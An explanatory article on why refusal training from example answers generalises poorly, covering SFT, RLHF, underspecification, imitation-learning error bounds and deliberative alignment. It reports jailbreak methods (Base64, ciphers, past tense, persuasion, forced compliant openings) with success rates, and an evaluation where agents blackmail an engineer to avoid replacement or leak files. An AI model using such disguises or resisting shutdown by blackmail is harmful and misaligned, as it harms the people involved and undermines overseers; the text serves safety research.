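# Why safety training on example answers generalises poorly to unfamiliar situations, and whether training on reasoning helps

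## How models are taught safe behaviour from example answers

A large language model is a program that predicts text, one small piece at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others build assistants from these programs. Part of that work is safety training, which aims to make the assistant refuse dangerous requests and act decently when it has the chance to do harm. Developers usually start by collecting sensitive requests, pairing each with a good answer, and training the model to copy the answers. This works fairly well on requests similar to those in the collection, but researchers disagree about how well it works in other situations and what to add to it.

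### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage of its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. Next comes midtraining, which works the same way on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens selected to improve code, mathematics and general knowledge. A further stage gets the model used to long documents. These stages took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the 32-billion-parameter model, and the other nine went on post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant.

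Post-training is necessary because likely text and good answers are different things. A pretrained model that sees a question may answer it, or may carry on with a list of further questions, since web pages do both. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses word by word. A prompt together with the response to copy is a demonstration. When the prompts are harmful requests and the responses are refusals, the procedure is refusal training. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of the field, write the loss, the number that training pushes down, as

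$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $r_1$ to $r_L$ are the response tokens, and $r_{<t}$ are those before $r_t$. Suppose the prompt is a request for help with a burglary and the response to copy is "I cannot do that", with each word as one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | Probability before training | −log | Probability after training | −log |
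|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| cannot | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| do | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| that | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Loss | | 3.22 | | 0.49 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance that the model produces exactly this refusal, which is 4% before training and about 62% after. The word "cannot" contributes most to the loss before training, so training acts most strongly on that word, which is where a refusal first differs from a compliant answer. The loss depends only on the given wording, so becoming more likely to refuse in other words, such as "Sorry, no", does not lower it. During training, the model predicts each word from the earlier words of the example answer, but in use it has to continue from the words it has produced itself.

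In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses instead of copying example answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give the better answer of each pair a higher score. It did so by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are its scores for the better and the worse answer and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the better answer leads by two points. The language model then answered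 new prompts, and an algorithm called PPO shifted it towards answers with a high reward, minus a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its fine-tuned starting point.

Developers have since simplified or replaced parts of this process. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. RL with verifiable rewards, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, replaces the reward model with a fixed rule that checks the answer, which suits mathematics better than politeness. In safety training, another language model or a classifier often judges the answers. In an experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a small model wrote eight answers to each harmful prompt, and the researchers discarded prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. Such prompts are no use to this kind of RL, which learns from the differences between good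 and bad answers.

Midtraining has recently also been used for safety. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on conversations, in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its own model spec. A model spec is a written account of how a model should behave and why; Anthropic calls its model spec a constitution. The documents read like articles or reports, with no user and no answer to copy, and the model learns from them as it learnt from web text. A post on the Alignment Forum, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, describes training Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the same order, first on documents and then on demonstrations in chat form.

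### Where the example answers come from

People wrote the example answers for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and the resulting collection had about 13,000 training prompts, some from the contractors and the rest from customers who had tried earlier models. More than 96% of the wider dataset was in English. The collection put little emphasis on safety by present standards. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors put helpfulness first during training, and prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

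A year later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggested that 13,000 examples were far more than necessary. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, without RL. Three quarters of the examples came from public forums and how-to articles, and were selected under strict rules. For example, an answer from the forum Stack Exchange needed a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and could not use the first person. The researchers wrote another 200 examples themselves and took 50 from an existing set of language tasks. Human raters judged the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. This result led Zhou and colleagues to propose the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style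 and format to use.

Their safety results fit the hypothesis less well. Of the 1,000 examples, 13 dealt with toxic or malicious requests, each with a careful explanation of why the assistant would not comply. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, a high rate for so few examples. On the prompts with malicious intent, it answered six of ten safely, though that is a tiny sample, and it was more likely to answer unsafely when the user left the intent unstated. The model handled unfamiliar ordinary requests better, failing four of the 20 whose format had no counterpart in the training data.

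Writing answers by hand is slow, and most of the work is now automated. Yang and colleagues trace the change to methods such as Self-Instruct, which used GPT-3 to expand a small set of human-written instructions into a large set of instructions and answers. Hashing methods find near-duplicates in the generated data, and then rules, quality metrics or another language model remove poor examples. Datasets have grown as a result. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the post-training mix of Olmo 3, which has 2.1 million SFT examples, about 160 times as many as InstructGPT had, plus 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mix, makes up 10,957 of the SFT examples, or about 0.5%.

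*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made a collection of advice on ethical dilemmas. The researchers cut the constitution into sections and generated situations in which a user wants help with a hard, fairly high-stakes problem. A Claude model drafted and revised the user's message, then wrote a first answer under extra instructions that encouraged it to follow the constitution. Next, it reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to match. For another collection, a language model acted as judge and kept only the transcripts in which the assistant had resisted a temptation to misbehave. People still shape such data by writing the constitution, the instructions and the judge's criteria, but they rarely write the answers.

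It also matters which model writes the example answers. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model as it trains. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) uses "off-model data" for responses written by a different model, often a stronger one. A strong teacher model can write better answers than the student being trained, but learning from them may weaken the student's other abilities. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instead has the student write its own safety examples while the researchers steer it towards refusal. A guard model, a classifier that detects unsafe text, then filters the results.

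Filters catch what is visible in an example, but a model trained on it may also learn things that aren't visible. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) generated about 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work, some with harmful steps such as slowing down another program's process, and then made a filtered version with every harmful step removed. Models trained on the filtered and unfiltered transcripts leaked confidential information in test scenarios at nearly the same rate. The study used one base model and a single prompt per scenario, so the result may not hold more generally.

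### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

Researchers call a situation out of distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training examples. The term is loose because a situation can differ from the examples in several ways. The training examples might show users asking how to make a pipe bomb and the assistant refusing.

A user may take a request that was refused many times in the training examples and word it in a new way. They may ask in another language, set the request inside a piece of fiction, or use a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around refusals.

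The harm itself may also be new. A training set about bombs and poisons has no examples of a user who wants help harassing a former partner. To refuse that request, the model must have learned something broader than a list of dangerous objects.

The setting may also be new. Many models now work as agents, which call tools such as a web browser or an email program and take many steps on their own. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells the agent to order the ingredients for a pipe bomb online and have them delivered without attracting the attention of the authorities. The harm is familiar, but the training examples showed the model declining to answer questions, and here it has been given a task to carry out. Claude 4's training had this gap. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all the RL environments Anthropic used to train it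 for harmlessness were chats with no tool calls.

AgentHarm tests that last kind of unfamiliarity. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 tasks, ten in each of 11 categories of harm, from fraud and cybercrime to self-harm and terrorism. They expanded these to 440 by leaving out details or adding a hint about which tool to call first. The 104 tools are simulated, so the email function sends nothing. In one task, the user wants a fake passport from a seller on the dark web, and the agent has to search, open a page and write an email. The grading code checks that the agent called all three tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and a language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. Partial success earns partial credit, and the total is the harm score. A separate judge counts refusals. Each task also has a harmless version, in this case reporting a lost passport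 to a consulate, so researchers can distinguish safe behaviour from incompetence. Among the models of 2024, GPT-4o mini refused 22% of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 62.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% and scored 13.5%.

### The agentic misalignment evaluation

Unlike AgentHarm, where every task has a user who wants the harm done, the agentic misalignment evaluation has no such user. Anthropic released it in 2025, and most studies on this subject now use it in some form. The model plays an email agent at a fictional company, usually with a goal of its own, such as serving American interests. While reading the mail, it discovers that the company is about to replace it and finds a way to prevent this. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns from the emails that Kyle, the employee who is to carry out the shutdown, is having an affair. The agent can threaten to expose him,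 raise its objections openly, or let the replacement go ahead. In other scenarios, it can leak confidential files or put an employee's life in danger.

Li and colleagues point out that this evaluation differs greatly from the short conversations in a typical safety dataset. The agent has a long context to read and tools to use. It discovers the opportunity to misbehave by itself, without receiving a request it could recognise as harmful. If it declines, it must accept being replaced. The evaluation therefore combines a new setting with a kind of harm that refusal training rarely covers, and a bad result alone does not show which of the two caused it.

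Studies usually measure the misalignment rate, the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful action, but they test different scenarios. Dixit ran leaking and blackmail scenarios 1,000 times each and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the outcomes. Kutasov and colleagues average the rates for blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. De la Fuente and Conmy average the rates for murder and exfiltration (smuggling out data). A 5% rate in one paper therefore doesn't measure the same thing as a 5% rate in another. The choice of scenario can matter more than the choice of training. In Dixit's tests, the same unmodified Llama model leaked in 4.6% of runs and blackmailed in 0.6%.

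A small number of runs can also miss rare harmful behaviour. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports replications of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario in which no model used the harmful tool in any of 48 runs. If each run had a 3% chance of harmful tool use, there would still be almost a one-in-four chance of seeing none in 48 runs.

Researchers have proposed several explanations and remedies for why models that decline politely in chat then blackmail an engineer. One explanation is that examples are not enough, because no collection of answers can settle the cases it leaves out. OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, trains a model on reasoning traces, the text that a model writes to itself before it replies, so that it learns to recall its safety rules and reason from them. Anthropic now puts more emphasis on teaching the principles behind the behaviour, through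 documents about its constitution and answers that include reasons. Other researchers hope reinforcement learning (RL) will help, arguing that a model that learns from its own attempts will generalise better than one that copies answers. Others think examples would be enough if developers wrote better and more varied ones.

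## The argument that example answers cannot settle new cases

The argument against relying on example answers is roughly that good answers are expensive, so a developer can collect only so many, and users will always ask for something the collection lacks. The collected answers don't settle what the model should do then, because many different rules would have produced the same answers. The problem is worse for an agent that works in many steps, since one mistake can take it into situations that no example covers. OpenAI adds that a model trained on answers alone has no time to think and has to guess at the standard behind them. Some of these objections apply only to SFT, while others apply equally to RL or are much weaker once the examples include reasons.

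### Cost and coverage

Cost is a weak argument against supervised fine-tuning today. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which introduced the method of that name, calls the "heavy dependence on human-labeled data" a major challenge for standard safety training, but does not estimate the cost. The objection was stronger when people wrote the answers by hand. In deliberative alignment, a model generates the training examples from the safety rules and a set of prompts, and a developer who wants answers without reasoning can generate them the same way. People still have to decide what a good answer to a hard request looks like, but reinforcement learning also requires that decision to score responses.

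A better argument is that there are too many possible situations for examples to cover. The AgentHarm test has 11 categories of harm. Suppose, using invented numbers for the rest, that a request can come in any of 20 languages and any of 15 disguises (such as a short story, a piece of homework or a cipher), and that the model may have any of 20 sets of tools. That makes 66,000 combinations, and the 10,957 examples in Olmo 3's CoCoNot dataset could cover at most a sixth of them. The problem is far worse for agents. An agent with five sensible actions to choose from at each turn has almost ten million possible histories after ten turns.

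RL has the same problem, because it also uses a finite set of prompts. Claude 4's RL environments, for example, lacked safety training with tools.

But a gap in the examples does no harm if the model fills it correctly. Someone who has learnt to add can add two numbers they have never seen together. LIMA was trained on only 13 safety examples and answered most of the sensitive test prompts safely, though few of those prompts can have resembled the examples. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,250 and 80,000 single-turn chats and then ran the agentic misalignment evaluation. At the upper end of that range, Qwen3-32B's misalignment rate came close to zero. This shows that a finite set of examples can shape behaviour in a setting that none of them covers. It does not establish that answers alone would be enough, because the examples included reasoning traces and there was only one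 training run at each size. Whether the model behaves well in a new setting depends on which rule it has learnt from the examples.

### Many rules fit the same answers

Li and colleagues suspect that safety training often fails to generalise because demonstrations don't fully specify the behaviour the developer wants. Machine learning researchers call this general problem underspecification, as in D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

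Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 prompts with example answers. Half are harmful requests that name a dangerous item, such as a pipe bomb, and their example answers are refusals. The other half are harmless requests that name no such item, and their example answers are helpful. Two rules fit all 1,000 answers: "refuse if a dangerous item is named" and "refuse if helping would do harm". The developer intends the second rule, but the examples don't show this. The model is then given 200 new prompts.

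| New prompts | Number | Item rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, names an item (building a pipe bomb) | 70 | refuses | refuses |
| Harmless, names none (baking bread) | 80 | helps | helps |
| Harmful, names none (frightening a former partner) | 30 | helps, wrongly | refuses |
| Harmless, names an item (whom to call about an old grenade in the attic) | 20 | refuses, wrongly | helps |
| Errors | | 50 | 0 |

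A model that has learnt the item rule gets a perfect score in training but answers a quarter of the new prompts wrongly. It would also get a perfect score on a test set drawn from the same source as the training prompts, so the developer would have no warning. The 50 wrong answers are wrong only because the developer intended the harm rule. A company that wanted a crude keyword ban could have written the same 1,000 example answers, and it would count no errors from this model and 50 from a model that had learnt the harm rule.

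More examples of the same sort don't help. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that an ideal learner should put on the two rules after seeing the answers:

$$\frac{P(\text{harm rule} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{item rule} \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(\text{harm rule})}{P(\text{item rule})} \times \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{harm rule})}{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{item rule})}$$

Both rules predict every training answer equally well, so the last fraction is 1 and the learner ends with the odds it started with, whether there are 1,000 answers or a million. A single example on which the rules disagree would change those odds. If each rule allows for 1% of answers being mislabelled, one refusal to help frighten a former partner multiplies the odds in favour of the harm rule by 0.99/0.01, or 99.

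The developer should write examples that separate the right rule from the wrong one, but this requires thinking of the wrong rule beforehand, and there are a great many wrong rules. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe a prompt completely, and that a rule assigns one of two answers to each kind of prompt. Then there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, kinds of prompt. If the developer writes 1,000 examples, all of different kinds, they leave 1,047,576 kinds open, and $2^{1{,}047{,}576}$ rules fit the examples perfectly. Each further example of a new kind halves that number, which makes little difference when the number is so large.

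Nearly all of these rules are absurd, and no language model would learn them. A pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of text about harm and may favour the harm rule from the start. The underdetermination argument proves that the answers alone don't single out the right rule, but not how often a model learns it anyway. Something besides the answers must determine which rule the model learns, and pretraining is an obvious candidate. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on identical data about cheese, and the models learned different values because they had previously been trained on different documents.

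The same argument applies to RL. If a grader rewards refusals on the 500 harmful prompts and help on the 500 harmless ones, a model that follows the item rule and a model that follows the harm rule both get full reward. RL samples several responses to each prompt, which may teach the model a lot about how to word a refusal, but it adds no new prompts on which the two rules give different answers.

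An example answer that gives a reason can separate the two rules on a prompt where a bare refusal could not. Suppose the answer declines to help with the pipe bomb "because it could kill someone". SFT trains the model on every word of the answer, and the item rule gives no basis for predicting the reason. The model might still learn to write the reason without acting on it, in which case it would refuse to discuss the grenade and fluently explain the danger.

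### Errors that compound over many steps

The argument about agents comes from imitation learning, a method used in robotics and game playing in which researchers train a program to copy an expert's actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains only on recordings of the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that treating imitation learning as ordinary prediction is flawed because the program's actions affect what it sees next. For example, a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so recordings of good driving don't show how to get back from the verge. A program trained on them that drifts a little has no example to follow, so it drifts further.

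Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations that the expert visits. With $J$ for the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ for the copy and $\pi^*$ for the expert, Ross and Bagnell's bound is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

There are two factors of $T$ because the copy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake may spoil every remaining step, which can be nearly all $T$ of them.

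Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It starts with behaviour cloning, which trains a copy to imitate the expert's actions. The copy then attempts the task itself, and the expert marks what it would have done in each situation the copy reached. These corrections join the dataset, the copy trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In the early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, so that a poorly trained copy doesn't spend time in situations it will never reach again. After enough rounds, the copy's total loss over a task of $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\varepsilon$, plus a constant, where $\varepsilon$ is the copy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself and $u$ is the most loss that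 a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

For a task of 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the formulas give these figures:

| Case | Formula | Extra cost, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 separate questions, where no mistake affects the next | $T\varepsilon$ | 0.5 |
| Behaviour cloning, upper bound | $T^2\varepsilon$ | 25 |
| DAgger, a mistake costs one step | $uT\varepsilon$, $u=1$ | 0.5 |
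| DAgger, a mistake costs five steps | $uT\varepsilon$, $u=5$ | 2.5 |
| DAgger, a mistake ruins the whole run | $uT\varepsilon$, $u=50$ | 25 |

The figure of 25 is a ceiling, and actual losses may be well below it. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before and at test time has only its own last prediction to go on. The expected number of mistakes is

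$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

which comes to about 9.4 for the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$. This is less than half the ceiling but still 19 times the figure for separate questions.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. DAgger helps when mistakes can be put right, and in ordinary agent work they often can. *PivotOPD* (2026) reports that guiding an agent for a few turns after a decisive mistake in a long run can restore success. But an agent that has emailed a blackmail threat can't take it back, and for mistakes like that, the theory gives DAgger no advantage over plain copying. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) raises a further, practical difficulty. DAgger assumes that the expert can judge each situation on the spot and is always right. In a long run with tools, a mistake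 may become visible only much later, and the expert is usually another language model, which makes mistakes of its own.

### Why errors need not compound

For over a decade the quadratic bound was the standard reason to distrust behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is avoidable without any corrections from the expert. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses. Let $R$ be the highest total reward a run can earn, $n$ the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies (ways of acting) that the learner chooses among, and $\delta$ a small chance that the guarantee fails. Then the copy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

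$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. If success earns one point, and there are a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 0.014, whether the task takes 50 steps or 500. If every step earns up to one point, $R$ equals the number of steps and the bound grows in proportion, reaching 0.7 points out of 50 for a 50-step task.

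This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. Their bound takes the error rate as given, while Foster and colleagues work out how low training on whole runs will bring it. Their proof uses the probability that the copy and the expert disagree at any point in a run. Until they first disagree, they face the same situations, so this probability is the same whether it is measured on the copy's runs or the expert's. If it is 2% over 50 steps, and every disagreement ruins the whole run, the expected loss is 2% of 50, which is 1. The quadratic bound gives the same answer, because one disagreement in 2% of runs means an error rate of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, per step, and $50^2 \times 0.0004 = 1$. By comparison, a copy that makes independent errors at a rate of 1% per step would disagree with the expert in about 40% of runs. On this view, such a copy has learnt badly, and more demonstrations may be enough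 to fix it.

The guarantee requires that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. The expert must also be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation, but people and models that write example answers vary their wording. For experts that vary in this way, Foster and colleagues found that when every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. The same is true of DAgger.

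Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. Copies of a simulated walker and of an Atari player did about as well, relative to the expert, over 500 steps as over 50. The exception was the one language task, in which a small GPT-2 model learnt from another to close brackets in the right order and did worse as the sequences grew longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself becoming harder. They note that the expert network's weights also grew with sequence length, which is a rough sign of a more complex skill.

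Language models are trained with the same loss, and Foster and colleagues make the connection themselves. If a reply earns a single score at the end, its length adds no penalty of its own. The assumption least likely to hold is that the learner can represent the expert, since a small student trained on a large teacher's answers often can't. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token training may then settle on a model further from the teacher than the best model the student could represent, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the reply's length. No objective that adds up losses token by token avoids this in the worst case, including those used in DAgger-style methods.

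Coding agents seem to drift in practice. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to copy a 30-billion-parameter teacher and measured how far student and teacher diverged in situations the student's own actions had led to. With SFT on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With a version of DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The 4-billion-parameter student fixed 27.3% of the real software bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified when trained with DAgger, compared with 22.9% when trained with SFT. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%.

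In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the student started each task and a stronger model took over at a random point. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the stronger model took over and fixed it. Training on the stronger model's part of successful runs beat ordinary imitation by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Both studies had students copy stronger models, a setup in which Rohatgi and colleagues would expect trouble, and both measured only coding ability.

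Compounding error is a weakness of SFT on another model's runs. RL largely avoids this problem because the model trains on situations that its own actions produced. Adding reasons to the examples doesn't directly address the problem, and it means the model has to produce more text.

But it probably explains little about blackmail. The theorems on both sides assume that the copy faces the same kinds of task as the expert. In the agentic misalignment evaluation, the task is unfamiliar, so the agent is far from its training examples before it makes any mistake.

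### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI gives two reasons why models with ordinary safety training still comply with some malicious requests and refuse some harmless ones. The first is that models must respond instantly, with no chance to work through a difficult case. The second is that they must "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples", which takes a lot of data and leaves the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests in the wrong place.

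OpenAI gives the example of a request written in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The user tells the model to answer without printing the decoded message. OpenAI's o1 model deciphers the text in its reasoning trace and finds that the user wants a way to pay that the police can't track. It then checks the request against the company's policies and refuses. A model without a reasoning trace would have to do all of that inside the network before writing the first word of its reply.

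A model lacks time to reason when it answers without a trace, but SFT doesn't require it to answer that way. Deliberative alignment itself begins with SFT on examples that contain traces. Time is also of limited help to a model that has learnt the wrong standard. A model with the item rule may spend a thousand words carefully checking a request to frighten a former partner for a dangerous item, find none, and help.

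The second cause OpenAI gives is again underdetermination, and it adds that inferring standards from examples wastes data. OpenAI also makes this criticism of RLHF and of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method in which a model judges answers by written principles. Both methods use the written standards only to produce labels, so the model being trained never sees the text. Like SFT on answers alone, they teach verdicts without the reasoning that led to them.

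Showing the model the text can remove much of the guesswork. In the invented case, the sentence "refuse if helping would do harm" settles all 50 disputed prompts if the model understands "harm" as the developer does, but that is a lot to assume. The sentence doesn't decide whether to help a novelist who wants a convincing poisoning or a worried parent who asks how teenagers hide drugs. A longer document with explanations would decide more cases, but it would still be finite and open to different readings. After training on rules without explanations, some models that Li and colleagues tested reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions.

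OpenAI's announcement doesn't test the two causes separately. Deliberative alignment gives the model both the written standard and a chance to reason about it, so we can't tell from an improvement over ordinary training which of the two the model had been missing.

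## How models trained on example answers behave in unfamiliar situations

Models with ordinary safety training rarely comply with a plainly worded harmful request. They comply far more often when the user disguises the request, and some cause harm that nobody asked for when they act as agents. In many of these cases, the model seems to have the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it. Researchers disagree about what guides its behaviour instead.

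### Reworded requests

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called one cause of these failures "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers many more forms of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read requests in forms in which it hasn't learnt to refuse them. One of their examples was Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. The largest models of 2023 could read it, but their safety examples were in ordinary sentences. Wei and colleagues didn't expect larger models to avoid the problem, because they learn to read more forms. The Base64 example is now dated, since by the end of 2024 OpenAI's o1 could decipher an encoded request in its reasoning trace and refuse it.

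*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, enough to produce the opening of a refusal. Making a model without safety training more likely to open its replies that way made it about as safe as a model that had been through the training. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. A model with shallow alignment does well in ordinary tests, but if anything leads it to begin a reply differently, it can continue much as it would have before safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models in these terms.

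Later work explains why training concentrates on the opening. SFT raises the score of each example word with a force proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that word. In the invented refusal "I cannot do that", the force is 0.75 on "cannot" and 0.20 on "that". Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that even a model without safety training tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training on the later words changes little. They prove that if the model gives every late word a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, then at the start of training

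$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) \rVert < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

The left side measures how far a small change in the weights $\theta$ can move the word probabilities at position $t$, given the prompt $x$ and the reply so far. $C$ is a constant. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the limit is $0.2C$. But when Lyu and colleagues tested two Llama models on 256 harmful instructions, the later words in the replies had probabilities of only about 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the limit is $C$, which is too loose to rule anything out. The force on each word is also still half its maximum. The measurements therefore support a weaker version of the explanation than the theorem does.

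Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give a different explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026). Early words influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many terms of the loss, while a late word contributes only its own term. In Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the safety-trained model and its base fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 some 20 tokens later. Both explanations predict this decline, so it doesn't favour either. Bach and colleagues also penalised, at every step, the words that the base model preferred more strongly than the safety-trained one did. This cut the success rate of attacks that force a compliant opening from 47.5% to 0.2%, so the model could evidently still continue safely after a bad start.

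### Knowledge that the model does not use

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether refusal-trained models are unable to recognise disguised harmful requests, or are able to but fail to do so. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on 5,000 harmful instructions with direct refusals and 30,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. They then tested the models on harmful requests, both plain and disguised in four different ways.

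Their main tool was best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers to each request and the attack counts as a failure if a classifier judges at least one of them safe. The paper's earlier version, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, gives these attack success rates, in per cent. "One answer" means that the model always picks the most likely next word.

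| Request | 8B, one answer | 8B, best of 8 | 70B, one answer | 70B, best of 8 | 70B, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak text from the web | 45.5 | 20.5 | 70.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| Framed as a cipher | 58.0 | 34.0 | 94.5 | 71.0 | 35.0 |
| Put in the past tense | 50.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| Wrapped in persuasion | 92.0 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 48.0 | 14.0 |

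Refusal training worked almost perfectly on plain requests but badly on all four disguises, and the larger model did worse than the smaller one on two of them. More data didn't reliably help either. Compared with training on a smaller set of 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless instructions, training on the large set lowered the 8B model's failure rate on past-tense requests from 66% to 50%, but raised it on web jailbreaks from 31.5% to 45.5% and on persuasion from 84% to 92%. The share of harmful examples also fell from about a quarter to a seventh, which may account for some of the increase.

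Wang and colleagues conclude from the fall under repeated sampling that the models know enough about safety, but that refusal training fails to bring this knowledge out consistently. But best-of-N is a lenient test. If every persuasive prompt were equally hard, the 8B model's 64% would correspond to about one safe answer in 18. A model that refused one request in 18 at random, including harmless ones, would get the same score without knowing anything about harm. Ruling this out would require putting harmless requests into the same disguises and checking that the model refuses them less often. Even with 128 attempts per prompt, the 70B model gave no safe answer to 14% of the persuasive prompts.

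The second part of the diagnosis borrows from domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another. Wang and colleagues use a classic inequality, in an informal version:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate, $d$ is the distance between the training and test requests in the model's internal representations, and $\lambda$ is the unavoidable error for a model of this type. The 8B model's error is 3.5% on plain requests and 92% on persuasive ones, so $d + \lambda$ must be at least 88.5 percentage points. The sampling results suggest that $\lambda$ is small and $d$ is therefore large.

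To examine $d$, the researchers plotted the model's activations at its 22nd layer. Plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from harmless ones, but the disguised requests lay among the harmless ones. The researchers think a bare refusal is so easy to learn that the model comes to rely on some surface feature of the training requests, which disguised requests lack. In the published version of the paper, they also attribute the problem to underspecification.

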